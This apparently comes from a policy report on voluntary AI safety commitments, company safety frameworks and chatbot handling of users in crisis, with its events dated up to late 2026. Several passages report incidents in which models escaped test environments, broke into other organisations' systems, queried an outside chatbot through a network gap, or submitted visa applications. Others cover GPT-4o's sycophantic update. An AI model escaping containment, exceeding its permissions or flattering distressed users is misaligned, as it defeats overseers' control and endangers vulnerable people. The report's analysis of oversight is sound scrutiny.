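Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of the summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from North America; Mistral from France; Naver and Samsung from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu from China. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later.

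The text has eight clauses. Five of them deal with managing risk:

- Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should take in foreseeable use and misuse.
- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company chose them.
- Set out the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds.
- Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it should not develop or release the model at all.
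- Keep investing in the ability to do all this.

Another clause requires companies to assign people and money to the work. The remaining two concern openness. Companies should publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models.

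The commitments required each company to publish a safety framework, a document on how it handles severe risks, before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This requirement was more precise than anything in the White House pledge, since anyone can see whether a company has published a document. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with such frameworks. All 12 were among the 20 signatories, though some had joined only after the summit. By that count, the other eight signatories were ten months late.

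It's much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework than whether it has one. In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public, and it published the first report on the model's safety about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, of breaking the Seoul commitments, citing the delay and how little Google had disclosed about outside testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Part of the dispute was over whether an "experimental" version open to the public counts as a "release", a term the Seoul text doesn't define. No official body was responsible for deciding who was right, and the matter ended with an exchange of statements.

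The thresholds are for severe risks, which companies have mostly taken to mean mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI itself. A chatbot that harmed its users one at a time might never reach such a threshold, however many it harmed. That could exclude harm to a teenager who confides in a chatbot, even though the commitment to assess foreseeable use seems to cover it.

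### The New Delhi commitments of 2026

Governments had become less interested in restrictions by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. MeriTalk reported that the declaration they adopted there stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the one from the first summit, in Britain in 2023, had focused heavily on safety.

Leading international developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, mainly so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also pledged to strengthen the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment would require a company to hold back or change a product, and the companies themselves judge whether they have complied.

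Both could still be useful to people concerned about chatbot harm. OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning is a usage statistic of this kind. If every developer published this figure each year, using the same definitions, researchers could compare products and see whether a redesign had changed it. But the commitment is about the economy, so a company could keep it without publishing anything on mental health.

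The promise about languages has a similar gap, because each company chooses which languages and subjects to test. A company could arguably keep the promise by testing only school mathematics in Hindi. Yet a safeguard that detects despair in English may miss it in Arabic or Hindi, where the expressions differ and developers have usually done less testing.

### Two wider scorecards

No study of the later pledges matches the one by Wang and colleagues. The nearest equivalents grade companies against standards that outsiders chose, so a low mark doesn't prove that a company broke a promise.

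The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of independent experts graded them in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people.

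The index relies on experts' judgement, so it is more subjective than a count of published documents, but it can take account of conduct. It is also the only one of these scorecards that deals directly with the harms in the lawsuits. Its advice to OpenAI was to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is closer in method to the White House study. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, two of that study's four authors, also work on the index. The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, from the data it trained on to how people use the finished model. In December 2025 the average for 13 companies was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had made the questions harder since 2024, so greater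 secrecy can explain only part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models after release.

OpenAI scored 35 on this index, after 83% on the White House promises a year earlier. The two results are consistent, because the transparency index covers far more than OpenAI had promised in 2023. IBM, by contrast, received almost full marks for transparency a year after a zero for the security of its model weights, so a ranking of "responsible" companies depends heavily on the criteria used.

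### The accord of September 2026

By summer 2026 the concern in Washington was AI systems that acted on their own. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House and the largest developers agreed on a voluntary framework in early August, but that the government kept its rules private and smaller companies complained.

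President Trump and six executives signed the next agreement, a two-page document, on 29 September, and Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social. The executives were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. The document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained that the first name comes from the term Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to use for AI.

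Each company agreed to put in place four layers of "controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduced much of the wording.

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also makes sure that they don't hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
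- **An internal team.** A group inside the company confirms that the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor.** The company works with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who makes a separate assessment of the same question.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

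The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

The external auditor is the most important addition. It checks whether the company's precautions exist and work, while the red-teamers in the 2023 pledge look for flaws in a model. But under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer whose monitoring is set to detect only requests about nerve agents and does so reliably.

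The accord also leaves open who may do the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how conflicts of interest should be handled. An auditor could check controls it helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and reports that list what the auditor left out. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but the gap is plain from the accord's wording.

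It is also unclear how independent the board committee is. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors who are supposed to check management owe their seats largely to him.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no new regulatory requirements, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) described it as leaving enforcement to the companies. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company must fix it and the board committee must make sure it does. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the government or the public about the fault. Amodei said on the day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

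No clause mentions children, mental health or people in distress. The phrase "areas like" could be read to include them, and so could the reference to alignment, which usually means how far a model behaves as its developer wants. A chatbot that encourages self-harm against its developer's instructions is misaligned in that sense. A company could therefore ask its auditor to examine how its chatbot treats users in crisis. Character Technologies, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023.

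Of the recommendations Wang and colleagues made, the accord most closely follows the one on matching promises to companies. It applies to six large frontier firms, though Nvidia's main business is chips. It is more precise than the 2023 pledge about who should do the checking, but much less precise about what they should check. It does nothing to support public verification.

### Progress since the signing

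At the signing, Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so no law empowers it to demand documents from companies or fine them.

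The task force's first "action" followed an incident at Anthropic in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The group had formally adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It started work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehaved, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government could in principle also learn about harm to users from these reports, but the examples that prompted the request were of models acting without permission.

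The accord had set no dates. On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed on some, which the White House then published on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance.

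The dates are an improvement, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But they don't make the promises enforceable, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still called the accord nonbinding. The order of the dates is also odd, because the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for having the minimum standards that auditors would presumably judge companies against.

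In early December 2026, the accord had an overseer without legal powers, and its signatories had promised to hire auditors within the month. Stan noted that those auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every date up to the end of January before an outsider had tested any of its controls, and its board committee could review compliance without an external report. The four layers don't require companies to publish findings, and the companies have set no date for doing so.

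Developers continued to make pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements on "human-centred" AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted the text over about two months, after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland.

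## Rules that companies write for themselves

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, but each company decides what goes into its own. Developers also write rules on how their models should behave and on what users may do. The rules on model behaviour deal most directly with what a chatbot should tell a person in despair, but they are closer to a statement of intent than a promise.

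### Whom the rules bind

**Safety frameworks** bind the company, but only on severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI uses it to track AI's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, to hack, and to improve itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers only catastrophic risks, and separate policies cover other harms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is similar and sets "critical capability levels" at which the company considers extra precautions.

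**Behaviour documents** describe how a model should act. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above the deployer's and the deployer's above the user's, and gives examples of good and bad replies. Anthropic's equivalent, which it rewrote in January 2026, is a constitution for its model Claude. The constitution has a few absolute prohibitions but consists mostly of reasons, which Claude is supposed to weigh for itself. Under one of its rules, Claude should direct a user to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if a deployer has told it to discuss only tax returns.

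Both companies use these texts in training. A bad reply shows that the model failed to meet the standard in the text, but it does not by itself show that the company broke a commitment. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it.

**Usage policies and terms of service** bind users and deployers that rent a model. OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, and it lets other companies offer Claude to minors only if they add safeguards. Developers enforce these rules, usually by closing accounts, and can change them quickly. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for instance, announced new restrictions on using Claude to find ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

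Terms of service can also protect the company from its users. In its reply to the Raine family in November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, discussing self-harm and bypassing safety measures. But OpenAI did not verify users' ages when he signed up, so the rule on parental consent could not have protected him.

### A teenager in distress

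In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. The model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, such as giving them the most freedom. It should also encourage them to seek support from people they trust, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what it can and can't do. Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she hates herself and asks it to keep this between them. Under these principles, a good reply would take her seriously, ask whether she is in danger, and help her think of an adult she could talk to, without promising to be her only confidant.

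The principles take effect only once OpenAI turns them into training material. People and other models score sample replies against the rules, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI also teaches some models the text of its safety rules so that the models can reason about those rules before answering.

Other training goals can weaken a rule's effect. OpenAI's Model Spec had included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025, but in April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users so heavily that it was withdrawn within days. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the restraint on flattery. Users may approve of replies that are bad for them, and a 15-year-old whose chatbot told her it understood her better than her parents did might well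 have given it a thumbs-up.

Testing should catch such failures, but only if it includes the right test. OpenAI's release checks that April had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model although some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. The length of a conversation also matters. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly mention a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A test that used only the girl's first message would miss this.

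In January 2026 OpenAI began to introduce software that estimates from an account's activity whether the user is a minor. If the software classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, ChatGPT may never apply OpenAI's principles for under-18s. If she is using a homework app that another company built on OpenAI's model, that company's instructions, filters and age checks also affect how the app treats her.

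Any of these failures can happen without anyone at OpenAI deciding to ignore the rule. A parent also can't detect them by reading the Model Spec, which describes what OpenAI wants ChatGPT to do but not how often ChatGPT does it.

### "Will", "aim" and "cannot commit"

The wording of a framework shows which parts the company is prepared to be judged on. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current version separates the company's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

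Anthropic's current policy uses firmer language about procedure than about outcomes. Anthropic "will" publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and will pay an outside body to check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic "expects" to stop small groups with basic scientific training from getting significant help with chemical or biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this. It also promises to either maintain the precautions described in its risk reports or report that they have changed, so it could drop a precaution and still keep the promise by reporting the change.

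Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments" but can still lead to work. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways round Claude's weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this in October 2026, nearly three months early, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

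OpenAI words its commitments more firmly but sets looser standards. It "won't deploy" a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. It will have outsiders test a model if it thinks the release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further by stating that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases, the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, as an "aspirational north star".

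### Who can change or overrule the rules

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to ask anyone outside its own governance.

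Employees are best placed to notice a breach. Both companies let staff report breaches, and Anthropic must update its board on these reports every quarter. It "may" also tell the public about a serious case. Neither framework sets its own penalties, although some laws now require companies to publish frameworks, and state attorneys general have begun to treat safety assurances as evidence of deception.

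In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline and left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter deadline encouraged rushed tests. Anthropic may well be right about that, and few companies publish lists of their own lapses, but a regulator would not normally let a company that missed a deadline set the next one.

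### If a competitor is less careful

All three frameworks have made some allowance for competition. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer February 2025 version, whether the company adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

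Anthropic lists the conditions under which it will delay development. If it has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will also delay as needed to match those competitors. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the more likely case, where several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless, though it says it would still "strongly consider" a pause.

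Competition is a weaker excuse for treating users poorly than for relaxing precautions against weapons. A rival's dangerous model might make one company's weapons precautions pointless, because a terrorist could use the rival's model instead. But a teenager in crisis benefits if ChatGPT responds well, whatever other chatbots do.

### Revisions in both directions

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

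| Date | Change | Effect | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Looser | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm, and other rules cover it |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from those its security must withstand | Looser | Insider theft adds little to the risks in question |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Stricter | Models could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
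| December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for under-18s | Stricter | Teenagers have different needs from adults |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise and adds risk reports and a roadmap | Looser on outcomes, stricter on reporting | One company can't make the industry safe alone |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its trust demand outside reviews | Stricter | Accountability |
| August 2026 | OpenAI makes monitoring compulsory in its most capable training runs | Stricter | A model broke out of a test |

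The February 2026 rewrite is the most disputed of these. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. It conceded that this had not yet happened. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says one original aim was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards, since they could not train the next model without them. Companies face much less of that pressure without the unconditional promise.

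In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice. But GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August, so outsiders now have more information, although there are fewer specific results they can hold the company to.

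In May, thirteen months after dropping persuasion from its voluntary framework, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework covers "harmful manipulation", a risk closely related to persuasion.

### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that applies only above a certain level of ability has this weakness, because someone must first judge the model's ability correctly.

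A second event tested the strictest rule in OpenAI's framework. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in hacking. It paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. The rule evidently affected OpenAI's schedule, but the company also sets the standard for ending a halt. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the company's models.

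On 18 November OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The most detailed news account is the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

- **Research.** OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they do, because it can't yet rely on a model's good behaviour.
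- **Use by staff.** Employees can give the model access to the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and it tests the model's behaviour beforehand.
- **Public release.** OpenAI publishes test results, has outsiders test the most capable models, and looks for dangerous use afterwards.

The document was partly a response to another failure. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. Its research systems can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

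These measures are specific, and an auditor could test the speed of a shutdown, but they do little for the 15-year-old. The investigations OpenAI describes for released models cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, copying of its models and misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI deals with users in distress under other policies, which have no equivalent three-stage review.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought fit, and the same discretion lets it decide when to resume.

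### Meta's guidelines on children

Companies also write rules they don't publish. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots used it to decide which replies were acceptable. One passage allowed a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Reuters, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards.

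Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", said such conversations should never have been allowed, and admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document. Two weeks later it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and stop discussing self-harm with them.

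The report established what Meta allowed its staff to accept, but not how often the chatbots behaved that way. Meta's explanation is possible, since people who approve 200 pages may miss an example, but it is hard to reconcile with approval by several departments whose job was to catch such examples. If Meta's policies prohibited such conversations, as Stone said, the people training the chatbots were working from a document that allowed them.

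The case is also a reason to be cautious about the documents that companies do publish. OpenAI says its public Model Spec may leave out some details but is consistent with what the company intends. Outsiders can't check that without seeing the instructions OpenAI's trainers use.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over four years. Few voluntary commitments contain a number, and the figure helped show that the company was serious.

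The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. *Fortune* later reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

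The sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Leike said publicly. A breach is still difficult to prove. OpenAI had not explained whether the team should get an equal share each year or could receive most of it at the end, or whether safety work elsewhere in the company would count. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the total in July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller part of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. Although the team it made the promise to no longer exists, OpenAI could argue that it still has time because the four years run until July 2027.

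## How chatbots are made to respond to users in crisis

A company's rules help a person in danger only if its software detects the danger and responds to it. OpenAI, which faces dozens of lawsuits over ChatGPT, has published a good deal about how it tries to make the chatbot do both.

### From detection to a pause

A chatbot's other safeguards depend on first detecting that a user may be in crisis. OpenAI trains its models to recognise distress and also runs classifiers, programs that sort messages by type and severity of risk. An explicit statement is fairly easy to classify, but a request for help with a letter giving away a dog is much harder unless the software also considers that the user wrote an hour earlier, perhaps in a different chat, that he couldn't go on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" for such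 cases. A specially trained model writes these short notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to acknowledge the user's feelings, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Newer models withhold the dangerous part of an answer and try to help with the rest. Classifiers also check the models' replies and block those that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors and people who haven't logged in.

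ChatGPT refers users in crisis to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and an international helpline directory elsewhere. Since September 2025, OpenAI has also routed some conversations that show signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults nominate a friend or relative to be alerted if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has a week to accept. If the software later detects such a risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send a message. The message says that self-harm came up but quotes nothing from the chat. The feature helps only people who have someone to nominate and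 do so in advance, and an hour may be too long in an emergency. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Later sections cover alerts to parents and threats to other people.

The last option is to pause or end the session. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. Ending a conversation can leave a person in crisis alone. Even when the session continues, models may not encourage the person to keep talking. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes two studies from 2025. Santos and colleagues tested six well-known models and found that few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues found that an open-source model became less likely to invite further talk as signs of suicide risk increased, contrary to good clinical practice.

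A poorly targeted filter can stop a chatbot from replying at all. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and found that one returned no text in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

### Long conversations, sycophancy and memory

OpenAI says its safeguards can fail late in a long conversation because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It did not explain how, but a possible reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After several hundred messages, most of that text expresses the user's outlook or responds to it. A reply that fits this text may be one the model would have refused to write at the start. Classifiers that score messages one at a time can also miss a user's slow decline if no single message is alarming.

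Sycophancy adds to the danger. A user who says that nobody would miss him needs someone to question that thought, but a model trained to please users may agree with it. That agreement then influences the model's later replies.

Memory, which carries details from one chat to the next, can bring the same ideas into a new conversation. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory can also protect users by letting a chatbot take an earlier crisis into account.

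Rein and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, collected 20 conversations with one of Google's smaller Gemini models, each about 40 exchanges long. Eighteen contained at least one serious fault. The most common was sycophancy, which appeared in 15 conversations. The model also encouraged emotional dependence in 10 and reinforced psychosis in 10. The testers were trying to provoke failures, so ordinary users would see them less often.

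Across all 25 models, the average score was 74.2% for single messages and 68.5% for exchanges of three to five messages, but the exchanges may simply have been harder. Clinicians who tried to mark which replies in a conversation were unsafe agreed little better than chance, so the researchers abandoned that measurement. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, nonetheless argues for assessing how conversations develop, because some users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

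### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI said that, besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

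The decision to release the update is more troubling than the training error. The model did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users liked it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the unease of some expert testers, and later described this as "the wrong call". A trial that measures whether users like the replies is badly suited to detecting replies that are too agreeable.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user ratings were good. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update, so his family's case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o.

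### After the Raine suit

A few weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it introduced reminders to take breaks. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model, saying that it gave poor replies in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o. Some users had become attached to the older model, and after strong protests OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

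On 26 August, the day the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI acknowledged the problem with long conversations and said that classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It planned to extend its safeguards beyond self-harm. In its example, a user who has gone two nights without sleep believes he can drive around the clock, and ChatGPT might treat this as a game. OpenAI also planned quicker access to emergency services, contact with trusted people and parental controls, and was considering a network of therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT.

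OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published a week later, included trusted contacts in its 120-day plan. OpenAI did not launch them until May 2026, about four months after the 120 days ended. The delay did not break a commitment, because OpenAI had promised only "a focused effort" to launch as many improvements as possible in 2025.

### The figures of October 2025

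On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users are in distress, along with tests of a new version of GPT-5. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people belong to both groups, so adding the figures would count them twice.

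The company measured the new model in three ways.

| Method | Comparison | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated replies in difficult conversations | New GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired replies (630 rated) | 39% fewer (677 rated) | 42% fewer (507 rated) |
| Software scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category | New GPT-5 against the previous version | 91% acceptable, up from 77% | 92%, up from 27% | 97%, up from 50% |
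| OpenAI estimated results in real use | New GPT-5 against the August version | 65% fewer poor replies | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |

The clinicians' results are the most persuasive, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and reported only relative changes. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40 bad replies in 100 to about 19, or from 4 in 100 to about 2. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

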